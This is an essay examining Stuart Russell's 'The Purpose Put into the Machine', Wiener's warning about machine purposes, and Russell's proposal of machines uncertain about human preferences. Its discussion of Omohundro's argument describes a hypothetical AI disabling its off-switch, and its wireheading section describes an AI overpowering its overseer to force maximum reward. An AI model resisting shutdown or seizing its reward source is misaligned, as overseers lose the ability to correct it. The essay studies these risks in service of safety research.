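# Stuart Russell's "The Purpose Put into the Machine" and Norbert Wiener's warning

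## What did Wiener warn of, and what did Russell take from him?

"The Purpose Put into the Machine" is a short essay on the risks of artificial intelligence by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. It appeared in February 2019 as the third chapter of John Brockman's anthology *Possible Minds*. The title comes from a sentence published in 1960 by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that people who give a powerful machine a task had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Russell explains why AI research had no method for ensuring this, answers colleagues who saw nothing to worry about, and proposes machines that serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are.

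Wiener (1894–1964) taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its last action and uses that to correct the next one, as a helmsman does when steering. Wiener explained the theory to specialists in *Cybernetics* (1948) and to general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950).

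The second of those books was the starting point for the anthology. Brockman, a literary agent and editor, read it only in the spring of 2016, and that September he met some of the future contributors at a hotel in Washington, Connecticut, to talk about AI with Wiener in mind. He tells the story in his introduction to the manuscript, then titled *Deep Thinking*. The US House Oversight Committee later released the manuscript among other papers, and Epstein Exposed's *Deep Thinking* (2025) is a scanned copy of it. Brockman commissioned 25 essays and left each writer free to mention Wiener or not. The contributors disagreed with one another. Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, expected continued progress in AI to set off a process that would probably kill everyone, while the psychologist Steven Pinker saw no law by which intelligent agents must become megalomaniacs.

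### Objectives and utility

A machine's objective is what its builders design it to achieve. It can be a goal (reach this address), a reward that the machine collects as it acts, or a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. Numbers help when outcomes are uncertain, because the machine can weight them by probability and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a route planner scores a journey as minus the minutes it takes. One road always takes 20 minutes, so its score is −20. Another is equally likely to take 10 or 40, so its expected score is −25, and the planner picks the first. It would make the same choice even if minutes were the wrong thing to count.

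Value alignment is the technical term for the match between a machine's objective and what people really want. Wiener discussed the problem of achieving this match in both his book and his 1960 article, but he didn't use the term in either.

### The book: rulers first, genies second

Wiener's main fear in the book was of other people. The danger, he wrote, "is not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948 and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would gather data on markets and average human psychology and compute the state's best move, as if government were a game. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to seize power by itself. He feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to tighten their control over everyone else, or that political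 leaders would rule by techniques so indifferent to human possibility that a machine might as well have designed them. He had the same worry about armies, corporations and large laboratories, where people serve as "cogs and levers and rods".

The warning that interests Russell comes a few pages later. Wiener complains that Americans have plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", by which he means the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He then uses fairy tales to warn that a genie found in a bottle is better left there, and that anyone given three wishes must be careful with them. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200, his son dies at the factory where he works, and the employer gives the father exactly that sum as consolation.

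Wiener uses these two stories to distinguish two kinds of decision-making machine. A machine that cannot learn is like the monkey's paw. It is literal-minded, and woe to us if we let it decide our conduct without first examining the laws of its action. A machine that can learn is like the genie, and is in no way bound to decide as we would have decided. Russell's essay quotes both warnings but replaces Wiener's "it" with "[the machine]" in the first, so a warning about machines that cannot learn becomes one about machines in general. This small change matters because Wiener offered advance inspection as a safeguard only for machines that cannot learn. He offered no safeguard for learning machines, which are the kind Russell is worried about.

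Russell dates these passages to 1950, but they appear on pages 183 to 185 of the second edition, which came out in 1954 and differs a good deal from the first. Steve Heims, introducing a 1989 reprint of the second edition, calls it more philosophical and less political. He regrets the loss of the first edition's bluntness, in which Wiener announced a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings". Brockman adds that Wiener softened the book under pressure from his peers. If anything, then, the fear of human elites was stronger in 1950 than in the text most people have read since.

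### The article: machines that outrun their makers

In the book, Wiener had advised readers not to take too seriously the warning in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon* that machines might one day dominate mankind. By the end of the decade he took Butler more seriously. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which Wiener adapted for the journal *Science* from a December 1959 lecture, opens by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. Wiener argued that machines can exceed their designers' limitations, and that in doing so they can be both effective and dangerous.

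Wiener's evidence was an IBM program that played checkers by giving numerical weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and mobility, then choosing the move with the highest total. With the weights fixed, such a program has what Wiener called a rigid personality, and an opponent can learn to trick it. The learning version stopped from time to time to review the record of past games, worked out which weighting went best with winning, and continued with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours, it played markedly better than the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker, who chooses the factors but not the resulting strategy. The programmer, whom Wiener does not name, was Arthur Samuel, who soon disputed Wiener's conclusions in print.

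Wiener then imagined the same technique in charge of nuclear weapons. A machine could not learn nuclear war from experience, because getting enough experience would probably kill everyone. It would have to train on war games, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, a machine that works perfectly may well find a policy that wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. This is the article's clearest case of a wrong objective.

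Wiener next compared machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to be useful and wholly obedient, and Wiener thought these wishes contradictory: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have run the lives of their duller Roman masters. The analogy is loose, since a slave already has purposes of his own and Wiener does not say where a machine would get any. But it does give a reason to expect control to weaken as ability grows.

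The bottle factory example adds the problem of not knowing when to intervene. A factory owner programs the plant for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The objective is wrong here too, since he wanted profit and asked for output. But he also lacks the information to know that he should stop the plant, even though he has a way to do it. Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they no longer sense the position of their bodies. Control requires feedback as well as a means of acting on it. With a machine that handles data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

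### The famous sentence, and the cuts

Wiener leads up to the sentence with a general claim. Wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" work together towards a common purpose, and communication between them about that purpose is incomplete, the results will be unsatisfactory. The warning follows at once. It is a long conditional, and Russell's essay gives a shortened version of it:

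| Wiener's words, in order | In Russell's essay | Their job in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| "If we use, to achieve our purposes, a mechanical agency" | kept | sets the scene |
| "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere" | kept | states the condition |
| "once we have started it, because the action is so fast and irrevocable" | cut | explains the condition by speed |
| "that we have not the data to intervene before the action is complete" | cut | explains it by missing information |
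| "then we had better be quite sure that" | kept, without "then" | makes the demand |
| "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire" | kept | says what we must be sure of |
| "and not merely a colorful imitation of it" | cut | says what the wrong purpose looks like |

Russell marks both cuts with dots, and a short essay has to quote briefly, but the quotation kept getting shorter. *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell's book, which develops the essay's argument at length, changes "efficiently interfere" to "interfere effectively" and omits the ending without dots. *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides by Russell (2019), starts the quotation at "We had better be quite sure", which leaves out the whole condition.

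Wiener's original sentence is about what to do when people cannot correct a machine. If they can watch it and step in, an imperfect purpose is tolerable, because they will notice the bottles piling up. Everything depends on choosing the right purpose at the start only when the machine acts too fast for people to intervene and its effects cannot be undone. In the next paragraph, Wiener names the mismatch of time scales between man and machine as one of the chief causes of danger. Someone who read that far would find several things to try, namely slowing the machine down, reporting its effects sooner, keeping its actions reversible, and improving communication between people and the machine, whereas someone who read only the slide would learn only to get the purpose right.

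The lost ending matters less, but it describes a particular kind of mistake. A colourful imitation is an objective similar enough to the real one to be mistaken for it, as points in a war game resemble victory. People are more likely to give a machine such an objective than a plainly absurd one.

The cut is somewhat ironic, because Russell's own remedy depends on continuing communication between a person and a machine about what the person wants. This makes the remedy closer to Wiener's remark about two agencies than to the clause that gave the essay its title.

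### Russell's argument

Russell relies on Wiener less than the quotations suggest, because he has his own argument, which starts from how AI researchers work. In the 1960s and 1970s they mostly thought of intelligence as logical reasoning that finds a plan guaranteed to reach a given goal. Later they settled on the rational agent, which perceives its surroundings and acts to maximise expected utility. Russell points out that in both cases the objective comes from outside the machine. Researchers adopted this as a principle, since a general-purpose system should accept any purpose as input, as a self-driving car accepts a destination. Some of the car's purpose is built in instead, because engineers write the avoidance of pedestrians into the steering algorithms without the car "knowing" that pedestrians would rather not be run over. Economics, statistics, control theory and operations research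 also assume that the objective is supplied from outside, and they offer little guidance on how to find the right one. In *Human Compatible* Russell calls this way of building AI the standard model, and it makes Wiener's know-how without know-what the working method of a whole discipline.

Russell uses the name "King Midas problem" for the trouble this can cause. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, but he realized too late that his food and drink would turn to gold as well.

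To explain why a capable machine can make such a mess of a reasonable request, Russell starts with what the request leaves out. Suppose the state of the world has *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge, Russell (2014) wrote that an optimising system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. This happens because the system compares options only by their effect on the *k* variables. If using a little more of something outside the objective brings any gain, the option that uses more scores higher, so the system keeps using more until the gain or the supply runs out.

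The essay gives two examples. A machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible might experiment on the entire human population. If every extra subject speeds up the search slightly, and the objective ignores harm to them, the machine does best by using everyone. A machine told to de-acidify the oceans might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere as a side effect.

Russell uses a self-driving car to show the limits of fixing an objective by adding whatever is missing. A car told to reach the airport as fast as possible drives at 180 miles per hour. If the speed limit is added, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic. With enough further additions, it will drive more or less competently. This approach may work for driving, because engineers can find most of the omissions in simulators and in millions of miles of supervised testing. Russell argues that a superintelligent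 system acting on the whole world could not be tested this way first.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes Russell's 2014 premise as not immediately obvious. The premise probably holds when the objective is to make some quantity as large or as small as possible, but it might not if the variables only have to take plausible values. An omitted variable that has no bearing on the objective may also stay where it is. The premise is therefore a tendency rather than a theorem, and Russell words it that way, with "often" in 2014 and "may" in the essay. A tendency is enough for his purposes, because a single omitted variable can be something as vital as oxygen.

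The second premise comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will act to preserve themselves, even without a survival instinct. Almost any objective gives a machine a reason to stay on, because it can achieve nothing once it is switched off. As Russell puts it in *Human Compatible*, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Staying on is therefore an instrumental goal, a subgoal that serves nearly any final goal, and nobody has to program it in. Acquiring money and computing power are other instrumental goals. Russell already listed the acquisition of physical and computational resources alongside survival in his 2014 comment, which is reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*. On Omohundro's argument, a superintelligent machine with an off-switch will take steps to disable it.

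Together, the premises lead to Russell's conclusion that people will probably leave something important out of the objective, a powerful optimiser may sacrifice it, and the same machine will have a reason to stop them from correcting the mistake. Russell and Wiener both describe machines that people cannot interfere with, but for different reasons. Wiener's bottle manufacturer has a working switch but doesn't know he should use it, whereas Russell's operators may see the damage clearly and find the switch disabled. Slower machines and better reporting would help the manufacturer a great deal but would do much less against a machine that resists correction, which is why Russell looks for the remedy in the objective itself.

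The conclusion depends on the machine being capable enough to foresee being switched off and act to prevent it. It also assumes that the machine has a definite objective and treats it as settled, which is easy to miss because this assumption is part of the standard model. Russell limits the self-preservation argument to "more or less any definite objective". A machine that was unsure what people wanted could take someone reaching for the switch as evidence that it was about to do something wrong. The off-switch game is a small model for working out when that evidence would be reason enough for the machine to let itself be switched off.

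## Why did AI researchers set the warning aside?

Russell argues that AI researchers set Wiener's warning aside because it fell outside their field. AI research, he writes, "studies the ability to achieve objectives, not the design of those objectives". Under the standard model, somebody else decides what is worth achieving before the researcher's work begins.

Because of this habit, the self-driving car in Russell's example avoids pedestrians without "knowing" that they prefer not to be hit, so it has no basis for working out what else they might mind.

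The habit also let researchers compare two programs by how well each one reached a fixed goal. And in the tasks that became AI's early showpieces, the stated goal covered nearly everything people wanted. Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins*, a history column, describes the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that searched through chains of logical steps for a proof of a given theorem. Someone who asks for a proof wants a proof, and a checkers program does no harm by winning too many games. Researchers trained on such problems could easily come to see choosing the objective as someone else's job.

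Russell identifies an assumption in the field's methods, but he doesn't trace who read Wiener or what they thought of his warning. The historical evidence is patchy, and the best of it concerns Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had alarmed Wiener.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. He wrote that "a machine is not a genie" (reprinted in part in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*), and that it does not work by magic and has no will. Except when a machine malfunctions, Samuel argued, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Pessimists Archive). Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified.

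This is a reasonable answer to the idea that machines might develop a will of their own, and Wiener had invited it by writing about clever slaves and the dominance of machines. But it doesn't answer his warning about purposes, because people can put the wrong purpose into a machine. Wiener's factory makes the bottles exactly as its owner ordered. Wiener assumed that the machine would obey. In a 1949 draft for *The New York Times*, which the editor turned down, he predicted that machines would do what people ask, "and not what we ought to ask them to do".

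Samuel also concedes that a machine can have subsidiary intentions, and he may not have noticed that these could include staying on. Like Samuel's machine, Omohundro's needs no will. It protects its off-switch because it derives the subgoal of staying on from the task its programmer gave it.

Wiener had already granted part of Samuel's case. He accepted that people may be able to understand every element of a machine's behaviour "sooner or later", but he worried that this understanding might come long after the machine had finished its task. Writing all the rules doesn't solve this problem, because a programmer may still be unable to foresee in time what the machine will do when it follows them.

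Samuel held to his view for the rest of his career. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, reported that Samuel expected machines to rewrite their own rules and design more powerful successors, but only after people had shown them how. Samuel acknowledged that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, but he guessed that building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

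Samuel (1981) was blunter in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, where he commented on Wiener's 1952 paper about automatic factories. He wrote that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and did not live to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". Yet he also faulted the 1952 paper for complacency. Wiener had been calm then partly because he thought computers would always be severely limited, and Samuel pointed out how quickly they outgrew those limits.

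Together, Samuel's two remarks make a fair argument that computers became far more capable than Wiener had expected and no disaster followed. That counts against anyone who predicted a disaster by 1981, but it is weak evidence against a warning about machines that people cannot interfere with, because almost all computers in 1981 were easy to switch off.

### The break with cybernetics

John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. In McCarthy (2000), a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that one reason for the term "was to escape association with 'cybernetics'". The concentration of cybernetics on analog feedback seemed misguided to him, and he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field,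 told McCarthy that Wiener hadn't influenced him, because he disagreed with Wiener's ideas.

McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" five years before Wiener's article appeared in *Science*, so his choice was not the point at which AI rejected the warning. He said he objected to a technical approach and to associating with Wiener, and he did not mention Wiener's views on purposes.

The break may still have mattered indirectly. According to Communications of the ACM, AI's leaders spent the 1960s drawing firm boundaries that excluded some of the topics and methods of cybernetics. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon founded the three leading American centres for AI research between them, so their preferences had wide influence. Students there would probably have had more reason to read Wiener if the field had counted him as a founder. This is an inference, and the recollections of two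 founders cannot establish how a whole profession received a four-page article.

Staying with cybernetics would not have filled the gap Russell describes. Cybernetics studied how systems steer towards a goal, and Russell lists its close relative in engineering, control theory, among the disciplines that take the objective as given.

Some people did take up Wiener's theme. Burck describes an article in *Science* by David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist. They imagined a computer that plots a highway's route from physical factors without accounting for the ugliness the road will create, an early case of a variable missing from the objective. They also feared that military computers would react before the people nominally in charge had time to judge. They wrote that mechanised systems should not make decisions about human affairs without people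 reviewing those decisions "until we can determine more perfectly what we want from the machines".

Burck thought Johnson and Kobler's case one-sided, though he conceded that only fools would ignore it. He also reported that military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed. Some computer people complained that Johnson and Kobler must think computer owners "vastly stupid". The same complaint reappeared half a century later in response to Russell's side of the argument.

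### Russell's list of objections

In a section called "1001 Reasons to Pay No Attention," Russell answers seven such reasons, which he attributes mainly to AI researchers. The footnotes in the copy at Epstein Exposed identify some of the people he means.

One objection is that people can always switch the machine off. The AI researcher Jeff Hawkins had written that some intelligent machines would exist only within computer networks, and that turning off a network is always possible, "even if painful". Russell replies that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that. He compares the objection to saying that nobody need fear losing to the chess computer Deep Blue, because one only has to make the right moves. This is a good reply if the machine can out-think its operators, but Hawkins may well be right about weaker machines.

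Others hold that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible. Russell finds this strange coming from AI researchers, who have been rebutting the same claim from philosophers and mathematicians since Turing. He compares them to a bus driver who accelerates towards a cliff and assures the passengers that the fuel will run out first. His example is the 2016 report of AI100, a study sponsored by Stanford University. The report says there is no "race of superhuman robots" on the horizon "or probably even possible", which is milder than saying that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible.

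Impossibility arguments were shaky in the 1960s too. Burck repeated an estimate that duplicating the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion. But his article's figures, 10 billion cells at 5 cents each and an average of 100 connections per cell at 1 cent each, add up to about $10.5 billion, roughly one hundred-millionth of that estimate.

The AI100 panel also found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat. Russell answers that the concern never depended on the threat being imminent. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who states in *Superintelligence* (2014) that he is not predicting that a breakthrough is near.

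Critics have also called people who raise the warning Luddites. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave its 2015 Luddite of the Year award to a group that included Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and, apparently, Russell. He replies that a definition of "Luddite" that includes Turing, Wiener, Minsky and Bill Gates is odd, and that nuclear engineers who want to control fission are not "anti-physics".

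The technology writer Kevin Kelly objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell accepts that it has many dimensions, and says that IQ is a crude measure of people and a useless one for the AI systems of his day. But if Kelly were right, "smarter than gorillas" would be meaningless too, and gorillas would have nothing to fear from humans. One species can endanger another even if it lacks some abilities, such as an appreciation of music.

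The gorilla example refutes the claim that there is no risk, but it doesn't show how quickly a risk could grow. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in the same anthology, Pinker calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets" and argues that any real system must learn about the world one domain at a time, at the pace of physical events. If he is right, a machine could still become dangerous, but people would have longer to notice.

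### "It's too soon to worry"

Russell replies to this objection that if a danger will arrive in year *T* and a solution takes *L* years to develop, work has to start by *T* − *L*. He imagines an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2067. If deflecting it took 30 years of preparation, work would have to begin by 2037.

With AI, both the time needed to find a solution and the time until dangerous machines arrive are uncertain, which makes waiting harder to justify. Suppose a solution takes 20 years, and there is a one-in-ten chance that dangerous machines will arrive within that time. Somebody who starts today already has a one-in-ten chance of finishing too late, and every year of delay increases that chance.

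The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligent AI to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Russell thinks this comparison implies that the risk is remote and manageable, and also that nobody is seriously trying to do what would cause it. But the world already devotes huge resources to making AI more capable. He suggests that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

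Russell answers the claim of impossibility with a story from nuclear physics that shows how badly experts can misjudge timing. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard invented the neutron-induced chain reaction, and a few years later he demonstrated one in a laboratory at Columbia University.

Russell chose the story of Rutherford's mistake with hindsight, and AI has its own examples of experts expecting progress too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he still stood by the forecast when Burck wrote in 1964. A computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Expert forecasts about AI have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic, which supports Russell's point about uncertainty better than Rutherford's mistake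 does on its own.

Ng's side could make a better argument, which Russell's essay doesn't address. Early work may be wasted if nobody yet knows what the dangerous machines will look like. An engineer who set out in 1900 to make air travel safe might have spent years on balloons. In 2019 this was a serious reason to put only modest effort into the problem, but hardly a reason to ignore it.

By late 2026 the case for waiting is much weaker. In his 2019 chapter, Pinker wrote that AI systems succeeded only where inputs and outputs were well defined, training data was vast, and no "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning" was necessary. That no longer describes the best systems, which reason through long problems in many fields and carry out extended tasks on their own. Nobody can tell from this progress when superintelligence will arrive. But researchers no longer have to guess at the whole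 design, because they can study capable, general-purpose systems directly. There is also less time left in which the problem can be called premature.

### "A clever machine would know better"

The sixth objection Russell lists is that a machine clever enough to do serious harm would also be clever enough to adopt "appropriate and altruistic objectives". He cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks as an example. But in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) made a narrower claim, about what a machine would understand rather than whether it would be altruistic. He thought it impossible for a program to be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals that people had set it, yet not understand the problems it was causing those people.

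Brooks saw this fear as one of several products of bad forecasting. In an extract in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), he describes both AI with hostile values and the mass destruction of jobs as "things that are not going to happen". He supports the point about jobs by noting that no robots were working in one occupation that forecasters expected machines to take over.

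Pinker develops the case further. He agrees with Russell that goals are separate from intelligence, writing, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that humans want to dominate because of natural selection, and that a machine without that history has no reason to share the desire. He then calls the disaster scenarios about value alignment "self-refuting", for two reasons.

Pinker objects to two assumptions in the disaster scenarios. The first is that humans gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI would be "so idiotic" as to hand it control of the world without testing it. The second is that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would wreck everything through an elementary misunderstanding. He argues that balancing conflicting goals "*is* intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He says the same of working out what a speaker means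 in context.

Russell answers that a machine cannot work out the right objective from the world just by being intelligent. Nobody can tell from the design of a chessboard and its pieces that the aim is checkmate, because the same set serves for suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces. Whether an outcome is good also depends on who is affected, since a robot that turned the planet into paper clips would be a tragedy for people but good for iron-eating bacteria.

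This counts against the view that intelligence brings good values with it. It only partly answers Brooks and Pinker, because people's intentions are facts about the world that a machine could learn. If it watched enough games, it could learn that these players are trying to give checkmate. But it could know this and still be playing suicide chess. Pinker's example of a machine told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level can be read the same way. If its objective counts only the water level, the machine may understand that opening the gates will drown a town and that the townspeople would object, but neither fact changes its score.

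The disagreement therefore depends on what the designers have built. If the machine aims at whatever the speaker meant, Pinker's skilled interpreter is a safeguard, and more intelligence makes it a better one. But a machine that maximises the quantity named in the instruction will use its skill at interpretation only to maximise that quantity. Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something supports this, since a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. His remark about conflicting goals has a similar gap, because a machine can balance only the goals that its objective contains.

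His point about testing is harder to answer. He notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their twentieth-century highs, and asks why engineers should suddenly abandon the habits that achieved this. But by his own account, those gains came from feedback, as governments and engineers studied accident statistics and changed the designs. That method works only if people survive the accidents and can still correct the machines, and Wiener was warning about machines that people could no longer correct.

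### Was it defensiveness?

Russell says the objections he lists "reflect a natural defensive reaction", perhaps combined with a lack of imagination. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Samuel was defending his own program and his employer's business when he answered Wiener, and both the word "paranoid" and the Luddite award were name-calling rather than technical criticism.

But a weak argument isn't evidence of why somebody made it, and Russell offers no other evidence of motive. Pinker is a psychologist with no AI research of his own to protect. Brooks has spent his career in robotics, but he wasn't complacent about technology. His chapter in the anthology describes the present situation as perhaps "much more pernicious than even" Wiener's "worst imagined fears". Pinker also guesses at his opponents' motives. He traces the fear of an AI takeover to people who project "a parochial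 alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, but that doesn't refute Omohundro, whose argument doesn't depend on AI having such a psychology.

The charge is plausible for a few individuals but unsupported for the profession as a whole. Russell's own diagnosis offers a better explanation. People who have spent their careers finding ways to reach a given objective will tend to mistake a warning about objectives for one about rebellious machines, as Samuel did with Wiener's in 1960.

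## How would a machine that is unsure of our preferences work?

Russell wants designers to choose the right problem before they build the machine. He writes that if superintelligent systems came to us as black boxes from outer space, there would be no hope of controlling them. But people will design these systems, so they can first define a formal problem, F, and then build machines that solve it. Russell wants an F whose solution is certain to please us, no matter how perfectly a machine solves it. He calls AI built to solve such a problem provably beneficial.

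This test is demanding because F has to stay good as the machine gets better at solving it, and many objectives are harmless only while the machine is weak. Wiener's factory owner, for example, would have been safe with a plant that made bottles slowly.

### A bad choice of F

Russell gives an example of a problem F that fails. A person watches the machine and regularly gives it a reward, which is a number for how well it has behaved, and F is to collect the largest expected total reward. The best solution is to take control of the person and force them to give the maximum reward every time, even though F sounds like a way of training good behaviour.

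Suppose, for example, that the person gives a score from 0 to 10 each day, and honest work earns 8 on average. An honest machine collects 8,000 points over 1,000 days. A machine that spends 20 days overpowering the person, earning nothing, and then forces the person to give a 10 every day collects 9,800. A machine too weak to overpower anyone will stick to honest work, so the fault in F stays hidden until the machine is strong enough to exploit it.

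This is wireheading, which means gaining reward by seizing control of its source instead of doing the task. The name comes from the observation that people can do the same if they are able to stimulate their brain's pleasure centres electrically.

In slides for a workshop, Russell (2017) proposed treating a reward signal as a human action that provides information. The machine's objective is whatever the person wants, and the reward signal is only evidence about it. A signal extracted by force is useless as evidence, just as a thermometer held over a match no longer shows the temperature of the room.

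### Preferences as the objective

Russell's own candidate for F assumes that a person, given enough time and unlimited visual aids, could compare two complete future lives and say which they preferred, or that they didn't mind. The machine's problem is to satisfy such preferences as fully as possible, starting without knowing what they are. It represents this preference uncertainty by giving a probability to each set of preferences the person might have, and it adjusts these probabilities as evidence comes in.

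The machine's evidence about our preferences is every choice that people have ever made. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) includes inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artefacts and social structures. An instruction is therefore evidence of what somebody wants, and the machine has to weigh it with other evidence. King Midas's wish would be good evidence that he wanted to be rich, but other evidence would suggest that he also wanted to eat.

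The designers of this machine still give it a purpose, which is to satisfy human preferences, but they don't have to write down what those preferences are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, answers Wiener by saying that the best solution is "not to put a specific purpose into the machine ..." but to design machines that converge on the right one. The machine also doesn't adopt the preferences as its own. In an earlier piece for Edge, Russell describes a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

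Russell admits that the mind may consist of subsystems with incompatible preferences, in which case there may be no single answer to which life a person prefers. He thinks this would limit how well a machine could serve us but would not stop us from designing one that avoids catastrophe. He gives no argument for the claim about catastrophe, though it is plausible for outcomes that every subsystem would reject.

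A machine's uncertainty about human preferences matters only if the machine can learn more about them. If it can't, it may as well average over the possibilities and treat the average as its fixed objective. Russell explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this approach fails once further evidence can arrive, because the machine then has a reason to look for the evidence and wait for it. His new model therefore depends on information flowing from people to the machine while it is running.

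### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors turned this into a game played by a person and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world and act, and each sees what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and a quantity θ (theta) that describes the person's preferences. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. The best pair of strategies is the one that earns the largest expected total reward.

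Russell now calls this an assistance game, but the essay uses the original name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behavior, assuming that the person pursues that reward as well as possible and acts as if unobserved. But people behave differently when they are teaching. A surgeon with a student, for example, has a reason to point out the mistakes she is avoiding, which she wouldn't have if she were operating alone. In an assistance game, the person also has a reason to teach, because the robot will use what it learns to earn reward for her.

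In the essay's example, a human named Harriet collects paper clips and staples. If she has *p* paper clips and *s* staples, they are worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*s* to her. With θ = 1 she would care only about paper clips, and with θ = 0 only about staples. Her true θ is 0.49, so a paper clip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. Robby, the robot, begins by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. While Robby watches, Harriet makes either two staples, two paper clips or one of each. Robby then makes 90 staples, 90 paper clips or 50 of each.

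Without a demonstration, Robby would have to rely on the average θ of 0.5. Ninety items of one kind would then have an expected value of 45, while 50 of each are worth 50 whatever θ is, because 50θ + 50(1 − θ) = 50. Robby would therefore make 50 of each, as if it knew that θ was 0.5.

Harriet would naturally make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But suppose Robby assumes that she makes what she likes best. Robby can then infer from two staples only that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. On that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so Robby makes 90 staples. To Harriet these are worth only 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, Robby concludes that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on Robby's.

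The same comparison shows for which values of θ she should make one of each. Her own two items count as well as Robby's:

| Harriet makes | Robby makes | Total worth to Harriet | Total if θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| one of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| two paper clips | 90 paper clips | 92θ | 45.08 |

One of each is at least as good as two staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), so θ must be at least 41/92, or about 0.446. It is at least as good as two paper clips when 51 ≥ 92θ, so θ can be at most 51/92, or about 0.554. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the same limits. If only Robby's items counted, the range would be slightly wider, from 4/9 to 5/9.

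Robby's responses are still best if it knows that Harriet follows this rule. Two staples now mean that θ is below 0.446, in which case 90 staples are worth about 70 to her on average. The two strategies are therefore in equilibrium: neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Averaged over all values of θ, Robby's output is worth about 67.8 to Harriet, compared with 50 if it had learned nothing. Knowing θ exactly would add only about 0.0001, so Robby learns nearly everything it needs from Harriet's two items.

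This is not the game's only equilibrium, although Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that it is. Suppose both players use a reversed code, in which making two paper clips signals a preference for staples and making two staples signals a preference for paper clips. A Harriet who liked only staples would make two paper clips and get 90 staples. If she alone switched to the ordinary code, she would make two staples and get 90 paper clips she didn't want. The reversed code is slightly worse for her than the ordinary one, since her own two items are wasted, but neither player can do better by switching alone.

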